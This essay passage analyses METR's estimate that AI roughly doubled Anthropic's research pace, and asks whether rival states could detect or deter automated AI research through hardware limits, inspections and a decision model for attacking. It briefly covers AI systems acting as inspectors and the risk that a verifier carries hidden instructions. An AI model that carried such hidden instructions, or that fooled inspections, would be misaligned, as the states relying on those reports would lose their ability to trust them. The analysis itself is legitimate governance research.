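### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Along with the review, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which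 METR used mostly to analyse data.

Brinsa adds that the data included scores for unreleased models and the dates when they became available to most employees. Those dates matter because a model can help build its successor for months before the public hears of it. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but gave more access than METR expected.

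The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores have grown since October 2025 with how fast they grew from March 2024 to October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), equivalent to roughly two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the figure from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. It also suggested that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors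 do, in which case 1.4 is a poor estimate of Anthropic's acceleration.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but were substantially uncertain about this. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest cause of the speedup.

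Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. It let METR state its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid revealing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz says the redactions also cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

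### Which side of 2

A confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 cannot show whether the true figure is above or below 2. If the error stays in proportion to the estimate, a result from METR's method would have to reach about 2.5 for the whole interval to lie above 2, and fall below about 1.4 for the whole interval to lie below it. With the wider range from different analysis choices, results between about 1.3 and 3.5 would be inconclusive. Any measured limit has an inconclusive zone, but a speed camera's is a few per cent wide, whereas a laboratory could spend many months inside this one.

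The estimates published in the autumn all fall within this range. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of at least 1.5 from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and one of about 1.7 from the documentation for a Haiku model. METR later estimated 1.9.

Better measurements alone would not settle whether a threshold has been crossed, because people can disagree about how it applies to the same figures. If the pace of progress has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. This could count as a crossing under Anthropic's written policy, since total progress has doubled and automation is a substantial part of the reason, but it would not count under a rule that AI alone must double the pace. The August public statement seems to address whether AI alone has doubled the pace, because it compares the work with how fast it would go without AI.

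The choice of baseline is just as contentious. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, points out in an entry written after METR's assessment that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress did not double until late 2025, and it may have benefited from the same training method a year later. If that is the whole explanation, automation did not cause Anthropic's doubling, and the second part of the test fails.

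METR accepts that factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but thinks AI explains most of the acceleration now. METR may well be right, since it saw far more evidence than nostalgebraist did. But its reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't weigh them against the rival explanation.

By early November, well-informed people had reached different conclusions. Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment and has not seen the full version. She also reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in stock market listing documents filed that week. METR took a position between the two, considering it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July.

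Despite their disagreement, the parties agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, by a factor somewhere near 2, and that the risk from the July models was low. METR lacked unrestricted access, and a larger audit might have narrowed the range. But Anthropic's own researchers had better access than any auditor, and they did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI.

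A rival state would have to answer the same questions with a small part of this evidence, and it would be unlikely to do better. If it announced that it would attack once the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled, neither government could tell whether that had happened. A state might still notice a large acceleration, but this case shows that a doubling, measured against a disputed baseline, is too hard to detect to serve as a trigger.

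### Twice as fast at what

A state that used a speedup factor as its threshold would also have to specify what was speeding up. Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. In its example, training compute triples in a year and better methods make each unit of compute three times as effective, so effective compute, which combines the two, grows by a factor of 9. Doubling that rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for a factor of 9 × 9, or 81.

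If compute still only triples, better methods have to provide the remaining factor of 27. That is three years of improvement at the ordinary rate, so research on methods has to go three times as fast. Cotra starts from similar reasoning and estimates a speedup of about 2.5 to 3 times.

She then estimates how much faster the researchers must work. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour. After allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find, she arrives at roughly ten times, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model sped up their own work by about 12 times on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

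The table extends this arithmetic to higher thresholds. It assumes that compute keeps growing at its old rate and leaves out the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so the figures in the last column are somewhat too low.

| Overall AI progress | Progress in methods | Labour of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 3 times | 9 times |
| 5 times as fast | 9 times | 81 times |
| 10 times as fast | 19 times | 361 times |

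A company could therefore truthfully describe the same laboratory as 2, 3 or 9 times as fast. If a rival set its red line at "a tenfold speedup" in overall progress, but the laboratory's government thought this meant a speedup in researchers' work, one side would believe the laboratory had crossed the line while the other thought it was still far from it.

### Caution without an exact measurement

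Anthropic's threshold was still useful to the company despite the uncertainty about the figure of 2. Anthropic had to estimate a quantity it might otherwise have ignored and publish a view that METR could challenge. It can also take precautions when a crossing is only plausible, such as better logs and an outside review, which do little harm if they turn out to be premature.

The standard of proof should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If responding to a crossing that has not happened does a tenth as much harm as failing to respond to a real one, it makes sense to respond once the chance of a crossing is above 9%. The chance has to be above 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful, and above 90% if a false alarm is nine times as harmful as a missed crossing. METR's finding that a crossing was plausible could justify a precaution at the 9% level, but not an attack that might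 start a war, for which a government would want a chance closer to 90%.

Defenders of deterrence could reply, with some justification, that Anthropic's threshold was too low for their purpose and that a higher one would be easier to recognise. If METR's errors grew in proportion to the speedup, a true tenfold speedup in overall progress would produce estimates between about 6 and 15. Observers could not be sure that the laboratory had passed 10, but they could tell that its progress was faster than normal. The dispute over the baseline would also matter less. The difference between 1.4 and 1.9 determines whether Anthropic was near its threshold, but the same proportional difference would only reduce 10 to 7.4.

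That may be enough for a state that only wants to distinguish ordinary progress from something extraordinary. But an assessment like METR's takes eleven weeks. In that time, a laboratory moving at twice the old pace makes about five months of progress, and one moving at ten times the old pace makes more than two years of progress.

OpenAI's Critical level also accepts delay in exchange for certainty. A fivefold speedup that lasts several months would be hard to dispute, but after three such months OpenAI would have made as much progress as in fifteen months at the 2024 rate. OpenAI calls this part of the definition a lagging indicator. A company can accept some delay because it can halt its own work as soon as it is convinced, whereas a rival would still have to make its threat and wait for an answer.

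## What a rival state could see, and lines drawn on hardware instead

The people who disagreed about Anthropic's threshold had worked inside the company or read its reports. A rival state would mostly have to judge from outside whether a laboratory had crossed such a threshold. Coding agents are harder to monitor than a secret weapons programme because an AI laboratory openly sells the agents that do its research and runs them for customers on the same machines it uses for that research. A plant that enriches uranium to weapons grade has few peaceful uses, so a spy who finds one has learned most of what a government needs to know.

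### Products and research on the same machines

In May 2026 Anthropic gained access to Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its competitor SpaceXAI. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) puts the deal at more than 300 megawatts and roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips, which Anthropic can use to train models and to run finished ones (inference). Satellite pictures from before and after the deal would have looked much the same, although a different laboratory was using the chips. Anthropic also moves work between sites. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) describes software that assigns the company's jobs to four makes of chip across several cloud suppliers. An agent repairing a bank's payment system and an agent testing a learning rate for the next Claude may use the same chips an hour apart.

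Published figures on how laboratories divide their computing are rough. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used more of its computing for research, including training, than for inference in 2024, and split it about evenly between the two in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) adds that most of Anthropic's 2025 computing spending went to research and training. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are harder to assess because their parent companies also use AI chips for cloud customers and advertising.

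The part of research that agents lead is smaller still. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate that AI-driven research took about 12% of its research computing between 13 and 20 July. If research used 60% of all Anthropic's computing, a figure chosen only for illustration, AI-driven research took about 7% of the total. Doubling it would mean moving another 7% of the company's computing from other work. Outsiders don't know even the total to within 7%. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 somewhere between 0.84 and 1.72 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip.

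A laboratory can also switch chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI had an estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If half of them served customers and half did research, switching the first half would double its research computing without any new chips. Users would notice that at once. But if OpenAI switched only a tenth of its total, its research computing would grow by a fifth, and users might see only an ordinary shortage of capacity.

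As agents take over more of the researchers' work, more of the research also looks to an outside observer like serving customers. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, and someone with a detailed record of a site's power use might recognise the pattern. But an agent that designs and debugs experiments runs on a model that has already been trained, just as a customer's agent does.

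The models have the same double use. Abecassis points out in an essay for MIRI that a developer training a leading programming model will probably also make it better at AI research, even if that wasn't the goal. He infers that a state would have to draw a line broad enough to cover such general advances, which would include products that customers pay for. A government that accepted such a line would give up a lot. Anthropic, for example, took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about twice its computing costs.

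A model's abilities can also grow after training, as they did when a better harness improved the ELITE system. An inspector who tested a model with one set of tools might underestimate what it could do with a later set. According to Abecassis, even developers can't fully predict what later training and tools will add.

### What each kind of evidence reveals

Satellite images and power use are good evidence of a laboratory's size. Epoch AI, for example, estimated how many chips OpenAI had from the company's disclosure that it used about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI worked out which Nvidia chips OpenAI had probably added each year and how much power each kind draws in a server, and arrived at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. As a check, it made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing and got 1.64 million.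 The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000.

It is harder to tell who uses a site. Press reports widely agree that Amazon built a campus in Indiana for Anthropic, with an estimated 470,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is likely the only user of a second large Amazon site, in Mississippi, but finds this less obvious. Even if a rival knows a site's size and tenant, it can't tell from them how much of the research is automated. A laboratory could have the same buildings and power bill whether agents led 5% of its research or 95%.

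Chip purchases limit how many agents a laboratory can run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an open database of chip sales, estimated from financial reports and company disclosures. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Trade records can also expose purchases that a buyer wanted to hide. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

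But the number of agents that a given amount of computing can support keeps changing. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold that year. An analyst who assumed that the capacity to run agents had grown only as fast as raw computing would have underestimated it by 43% at the end of the year. The analyst also wouldn't know whether the agents were doing AI research or working for customers.

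Job advertisements are easy to collect, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of those from Anthropic and OpenAI. To a rival, fewer vacancies for junior engineers would be an unreliable sign of automation, because a company that is short of money may also stop hiring. Automation could also increase hiring, since a company has a reason to hire more researchers if agents make each one more productive.

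The companies' own publications reveal the most about the automated share of research. Anthropic published a figure of 26% for research led by Claude, and OpenAI published its agents' working hours. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic's stock market prospectus makes recursive self-improvement the company's core business plan.

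Companies publish reports of how much of their work agents do partly because investors like to read them. If a rival threatened to attack laboratories that had automated their research, companies would have a strong reason to stop publishing these reports or to understate their progress. A government project would have no investors to impress. A rival could learn less from published models and code. Leading Chinese companies release many of their models openly, so American analysts can test how good the models are, but they can't tell from a finished model how much of the work agents did.

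Spies could learn more. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that spying on most AI companies takes only an undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service. Staff messages might show who proposes experiments and who reads the results. But even METR, which had far better access than a spy usually would, couldn't determine whether Anthropic's speedup was above or below 2.

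Laboratories may also become harder to spy on. Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that mutual sabotage requires security strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival states to see in and interfere. A laboratory that improved its defences for good reasons could therefore make rival states more nervous.

### Arnold's observability argument

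Arnold's essay for AI Frontiers, published in August 2025, lists four difficulties. The first is that new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data can matter as much as chips and data centres. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. Senior officials from two American administrations said it had surprised them.

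Arnold's second difficulty is that a laboratory might achieve and use a breakthrough before its rivals understood what had happened. The third is that a rival would have to watch, by his count, at least a dozen American laboratories working on leading models, many of them spread over several sites. The fourth is that spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its methods, so better observation may raise tension.

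The number of laboratories matters less for automated research than for AI in general, because running a vast workforce of AI researchers takes many chips, and Epoch AI's list of the largest developers outside China has only five names. The first difficulty is the most serious, and gradual automation makes it worse. Foreign analysts could at least examine DeepSeek's model once the company released it, but a laboratory that goes from automating 60% of its research to 90% may release nothing that shows the change.

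Poor observation could, for example, lead Washington to see a bid for superintelligence when China is only stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, or to miss a new model design that put China ahead. Arnold fears that each side, expecting the other to strike on weak evidence, would feel pressure to strike first.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival has crossed the line, and the other side's intelligence services raise the alarm in 90% of real cases and 10% of harmless ones. In 1,000 such years, the 50 real crossings would produce 45 alarms and the 950 harmless years would produce 95, so only about one alarm in three would be correct. For nine in ten to be correct, the services could raise the alarm in no more than about 0.5% of harmless years. A service that relied on chip purchases and job advertisements probably couldn't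 do that.

### The circularity charge and inspection by AI

Inspections would reduce these errors, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to lead to inspections. They argue that a state that can disable its rival's project has the leverage to demand them, so it need not rely on spying alone. Abecassis calls this circular because a state must be able to monitor a red line before it can credibly threaten to respond to a crossing, but here it would be able to monitor the line only after the threat had worked.

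Abecassis thinks a state could break the circle by threatening its rival's other AI projects, or other assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, until the rival agreed to inspections. He is wary of this because states have reason to resist blackmail, and a government that had forced inspections would have to check very carefully that it was seeing the real operation.

A rival state could still see a refusal to admit inspectors. A government could announce that it would treat any large data centre closed to inspection as a hostile project, and both sides would know whether the inspectors had got in. But the threat would then apply to secrecy, and states keep secrets for many reasons. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States and Britain treated the country's incomplete cooperation with inspectors as a sign that it was hiding forbidden weapons, but they found no stockpiles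 afterwards.

Hendrycks and colleagues also hope that states will agree to be open with each other. They compare this to the Treaty on Open Skies, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they weren't hiding missile deployments. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect AI projects. The two states would first declare the limits their projects would observe. A verifying system would then read the code and commands on site and issue a short report, or only a verdict on whether the project had kept to the limits. The host could erase the AI inspector after each visit so that it wouldn't leave with the laboratory's secrets, as a human inspector who read the same material would.

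Such a verifier would need a precise question to answer. It could count the chips in a training run but couldn't settle what counts as fully automated research, so it would help states monitor a line but not define one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it report whether a facility is creating new destabilising models. A laboratory that ran existing agents with steadily better tools might pass every such inspection.

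Both states would also have to trust the verifier. Whoever built it could hide instructions in it, and the host could give it false records or move the forbidden work to an undeclared site. The two states could build the verifier together, and an inventory of chips would make an undeclared site harder to equip. Hendrycks and colleagues called such inspections "speculative but increasingly plausible" in 2025. They also reject a voluntary moratorium on AI development partly because nobody could verify it, but their own threshold has the same weakness until these inspections exist.

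In 2026, the closest thing to such inspections was outside review at the companies' invitation. In September, Anthropic shared measures of how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how a laboratory divides its computing power. It also plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor measures like these, verify safety practices and report incidents.

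If laboratories widely took in evaluators and published the results, foreign governments would learn far more about how much AI research is automated than they could from satellites. But evaluators who depend on a company's permission might not reassure a hostile state. For deterrence to work in both directions, Chinese laboratories would also have to open up. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to take in evaluators even if other companies don't, but it would join wider measures to slow development only if the rest of the industry did.

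### Limits on chips, data centres and training

Abecassis would set the line earlier, at something a rival can count, rather than rely on observing research practice. He suggests the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Barnett and Scher, his colleagues at MIRI, think rivals can probably see and sabotage each other's projects fairly easily as long as leading models need many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

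Chips are easier to measure than automation. The top of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's stock of chips was 1.75 times the bottom. METR's interval for Anthropic's speedup was slightly wider, at 1.87 times, and METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to get it. An inspector inside a data centre could count its chips exactly, but even full access to a laboratory would not give an exact speedup, because that depends on how fast the laboratory would have gone without AI.

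Gradual automation of AI research has no natural break at which to set a threshold, but a limit on hardware doesn't need one. If two rival states agreed beforehand on a limit of a million chips, it would be sharp because both could count the chips. The number could be arbitrary, since nothing special has to happen at the millionth chip. However, a hardware limit would also restrict uses that nobody wants to forbid.

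| Limit on | What a rival can see from outside | What the limit misses | Ordinary uses it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production of advanced chips | Factories, sales and trade | Chips already in use | Nearly everything that runs on new AI chips |
| Size of data centres | Buildings and power supply | Work spread over smaller sites | Cloud computing and AI products |
| Computing in one training run | Very little | Experiments, agents and better tools | Large models for medicine, education or translation |

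A limit on chip production comes earliest, but it would not affect chips already sold, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A limit on data centres would affect many companies that play no part in leading AI research. According to Epoch AI, the best-resourced laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at that time.

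Limits on training target powerful models most directly, but an outside observer can't easily tell how long a group of chips has been used to train one model. These limits also don't cover most of the research. Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a small share of spending on research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Much of the rest goes to experiments, which agents increasingly design and run.

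A limit on all research computing would cover those experiments too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software depends on research labour, whether human or AI, and on the computing available for experiments:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If agents increased research labour tenfold and research computing stayed the same, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. If research computing also rose tenfold, progress would be ten times as fast. A cap on research computing would therefore remove much of the gain from automation without requiring anyone to decide when research had become automated. In practice, the cap might slow progress further, because any chips used to run the agents would be unavailable for experiments.

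Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research computing as AI made its staff more productive. Accounting for this expansion lowers AI's share of the company's acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half, and Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours rules on research computing. The arithmetic does support a cap, but enforcing one would bring back the problem of shared machines, because a rival can estimate how many chips a laboratory has but needs the laboratory's records to find out how many are used for research.

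### A draft treaty with numbers

In November 2025, MIRI researchers including Abecassis, Barnett and Scher published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations and any use of more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. Smaller runs above 10^22 operations would need monitoring. States would have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility, where inspectors could check how it was used.

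The limit on clusters helps enforce the limit on training, because a developer who stayed just below the cluster limit to avoid inspection would need a long time to train one forbidden model. An H100 can perform at most 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision, so 16 of them would need a full year at top speed to reach 10^24 operations. At 40% of top speed, a more realistic rate, they would need two and a half years. At the same 40% rate, all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have performed 10^24 operations in about 12 minutes.

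Leading developers passed 10^24 operations years ago. A state that adopted this limit would be asking its rival to give up a kind of work it already does, which is a much larger demand than asking it not to take a future step. Barnett and Scher list slower benefits from AI among the drawbacks of a halt, but they accept these drawbacks because they consider the risk of catastrophe on the other paths unacceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep competing in AI and to build more chip factories at home, so a limit this low would defeat part of their strategy.

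The treaty's limits are also too low to enforce by satellite. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, so the treaty relies on tracking chips and inspecting facilities, which states would have to agree to first. A much higher limit, such as one on data centres of 300 megawatts, could be enforced by satellite. But a data centre of roughly that size can hold a huge number of chips (Colossus 1 has about 220,000), and a state could build several just below the limit.

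Any fixed limit also weakens as methods improve. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of an annual industry survey, reports that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 92% a year, though some of that drop is probably due to cheaper chips. Suppose better methods alone made each training operation three times as effective every year. After three years, a run of 10^24 operations would produce a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10^25 at the start. To keep the same models out of reach, the states would have to lower a limit of 10^24 to about 3.7 × 10^22.

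The draft treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, in order to slow this. Governments would have to decide which research the ban covers, and much of that research needs only small experiments. The hardware limits would be easy to state, but the treaty as a whole would again depend on a definition of dangerous research.

The United States and China would also have to agree on the level of any cap. Since 2022, the United States has received about 72% of the world's AI computing and China about 10%. A cap at China's level would require the United States to give up about 86% of the computing it has received in that time. A freeze at present levels would preserve an American lead of about seven to one, which China would have little reason to accept.

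## Why small steps weaken a threat

A state can issue a threat on its own, whereas a cap on computing would need both governments to consent. But a rival can get around a threat by advancing in steps that are each too small to be worth a fight. According to *Salami Tactics* (Maass 2021), the name "salami tactics" for this method goes back at least to the late 1940s. The Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his domestic rivals by getting them to abandon ever larger parts of their party, like slices of salami.

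The economist Thomas Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War in *Arms and Influence* (1966). In his account, an intruder starts on a scale too small to provoke a reaction and goes on "by imperceptible degrees", without ever making the dramatic challenge that would bring the promised response. Schelling also gives the example of a child whose parents tell him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, wades a little and goes slightly deeper, until his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

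### What makes a line hold

The United States and its allies faced this problem in West Berlin, which they had promised to defend although it lay deep inside East Germany. *Credible Commitments*, a university lecture, describes a scenario in which the Soviet Union takes the city without openly invading. After some border clashes, a Soviet division arrives to keep things calm. East Germany then closes the road to the city and offers to feed the people it has cut off. At each stage the United States has to ask whether this is an invasion, and each time the Soviet Union has an innocent explanation.

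The Western powers kept several thousand troops in West Berlin. They could not have stopped the Soviet army, but the Soviets could not have taken the city by force without fighting them, and killing them would have made it very hard for Washington to do nothing. The garrison was a tripwire that turned a question of degree into a question of whether Soviet forces had attacked American soldiers. It did not cover every move, and when East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, the West did not use force. Schelling thought the Soviets had probably expected the West to interpret its commitment leniently.

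Schelling notes in "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, that states sometimes make threats sincerely and then change their minds when it is time to act. Small steps make this more likely because the deterring state must repeatedly decide whether the latest step is worth a war, and for any single step the answer is usually no.

A limit is also easier to maintain at a natural stopping place. Schelling argued that enemies can agree on "no gas" more easily than "some gas", because "some" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. A state that wants to limit automated research can no longer set the limit at zero, because AI laboratories began automating some of their research years ago.

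Small gains often take the form of a fait accompli, in which a state takes something and leaves its rival to accept the loss or start a fight. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), the political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 seizures of territory by this method between 1918 and 2016. Over the same period, only 13 public threats led a state to hand over territory. His later work on crises describes rivals looking for gaps in each other's red lines and advancing through them without attacking.

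According to Maass, salami tactics are more attractive when retaliation would be damaging, when the other side is unlikely to reverse the gain, when each fait accompli is easy to carry out, and when the aggressor can calm fears of further advances. All four conditions apply to automated research. Retaliation would mean attacking the industry of a great power, and the laboratory would still know how to delegate its experiments afterward. It can give its agents more work without military force, and it can calm fears by truthfully explaining that it also sells those agents to ordinary businesses.

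Automated research differs from the Cold War cases because it can come about without a plan. Rákosi knew what he wanted in the end, but a laboratory may adopt each new agent simply because it saves time. A rival therefore learns little about the laboratory's intentions from these small steps, though they may still lead to fully automated research.

### A model of when a state acts

A simple model shows how much harm small steps can do. Suppose that a state is considering an attack on a rival's AI project, and that it acts when

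*p* × *L* × *e* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the rival reaches dominance if left alone, and *L* is the loss the state would then suffer. *e* is the chance that an attack works, and *C* is the loss the state expects from attacking, including from the risk of a wider war. The left side is the expected loss that an attack would prevent. If *L* is 100, *e* is 0.6 and *C* is 30, an attack prevents an expected loss of 60 × *p*, so the state acts once *p* passes 0.5.

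If the rival automates its research steadily and *p* rises from 0.20 by 0.02 a month, *p* will reach 0.50 after 15 months. The net effect of an attack would change from a loss of 1.2 in month 14 to a gain of 1.2 in month 16. A minister who proposed war in month 16 would have to explain what had changed since month 14, and could point only to a rise in the estimate of *p* from 0.48 to 0.52.

No intelligence service could measure *p* that finely. If its estimates can be off by up to 0.15 either way, the state may act when the true value of *p* is anywhere between 0.35 and 0.65, a range the rival takes 15 months to cross.

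| True *p* when the state acts | Months since *p* was 0.20 | Expected loss prevented | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 7.5 | 21 | 30 | −9 |
| 0.50 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 22.5 | 39 | 30 | +9, if the attack can still work |

A state that acts at 0.35 is responding to a false alarm and starts a conflict over a project that had a 65% chance of falling short of dominance. Even with perfect estimates, half of all rivals attacked at exactly 0.50 would never have become dominant.

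Acting at 0.65 looks like a success in the table only because the model assumes that an attack works as well in month 22 as in month 1. If attacks stopped working in month 18, the state would face a 65% chance of a dominant rival and have no way to prevent it.

The model also gives some support to the case for deterrence. Near 0.50, attacking and holding back are almost equally good, so a small misjudgement does little harm. A vague threshold does serious harm only if the errors are large or if waiting may remove the option to attack.

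### The last useful moment

A government can plan around the trend instead of judging each month in isolation. If *p* is 0.30 and rising by 0.02 a month, its analysts can predict that it will reach 0.50 in ten months, which gives the government time to warn the rival and prepare a response. If they are sure of that rise, they should raise their estimate at once, because the chance that the rival eventually reaches dominance already depends on the steps they expect it to take. An estimate that rises every month is partly a sign that the government keeps underestimating the rival's progress.

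A sudden breakthrough could be worse for deterrence than gradual progress. If *p* rose from 0.30 to 0.90 in a week, everyone would notice the change, but the state might have no time to deliver a warning. Gradual progress therefore does not defeat deterrence by itself. A state that decides beforehand at what value of *p* it will act does not have to argue about every small increase.

But a state that looks ahead may also have a good reason to wait. Suppose *p* is 0.60. An attack now prevents an expected loss of 36 but causes a loss of 30, for a net gain of 6. Suppose instead that the state waits six months, learns for certain whether the rival is heading for dominance, and attacks only if it is. There is a 60% chance that it will attack, with a net gain of 30, so waiting gains 18 on average if an attack would still work by then. If the chance that an attack would still work is *s*, waiting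 is worth 18 × *s*, which is more than the 6 gained by attacking now if *s* is above one third.

When *p* is 0.80, waiting is better only if *s* is above 75%, and when *p* is 0.90, only if *s* is above 89%. Two advisers who agree that *p* is 0.60, and who also agree on *L*, *e* and *C*, could still give opposite advice if one puts *s* at 90% and the other at 20%. The example also makes waiting look better than it is, because six months of watching would rarely settle the question, as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic suggest.

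Nobody has a good estimate of *s*. Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could block the attack, so *s* would fall to zero. Hendrycks expects a recursion to leave months for sabotage, but the number of months depends on how strongly progress in AI research speeds up further progress, which specialists cannot yet measure. This uncertainty weakens deterrence more than the small size of the steps does, because it affects even a state that has seen and understood every step.

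People who think through such a crisis disagree in the same way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed that the first state to develop AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to cut short its usual procedures. Officials would then have had less chance to catch a false alarm.

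Sarah Kreps argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, that a faster and more open race might be safer. She thinks the main danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. In the model, if *p* rose by 0.10 a month instead of 0.02, the rival would cross the uncertain range in three months instead of 15. But three months is hardly longer than METR needed to study one company. Miles Brundage objects in the same collection that speed is itself a danger, because developers in a hurry take less care over safety and security.

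### The cost of attacking an industry

The values of *L*, *e* and *C* are illustrative, and governments could disagree about them as much as about *p*. If *e* were 0.8, the state would act at 0.375, and if *e* were 0.4, it would wait until 0.75. This range is wider than the one from errors in *p*.

A value of 0.6 for *e* may be too high. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state could rebuild its data centres after an attack or move its training runs elsewhere. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Even nuclear facilities, which are far fewer, can be difficult targets. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reported in November that American and Israeli efforts had not yet destroyed Iran's facilities or forced it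 to negotiate away its nuclear programme.

Some strategists want to lower *e*. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive a crisis whichever way the technology develops. MAIM's proponents want the opposite. A reply from their side, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, argues that states should keep their AI projects vulnerable, perhaps by agreeing to keep their computing centralised.

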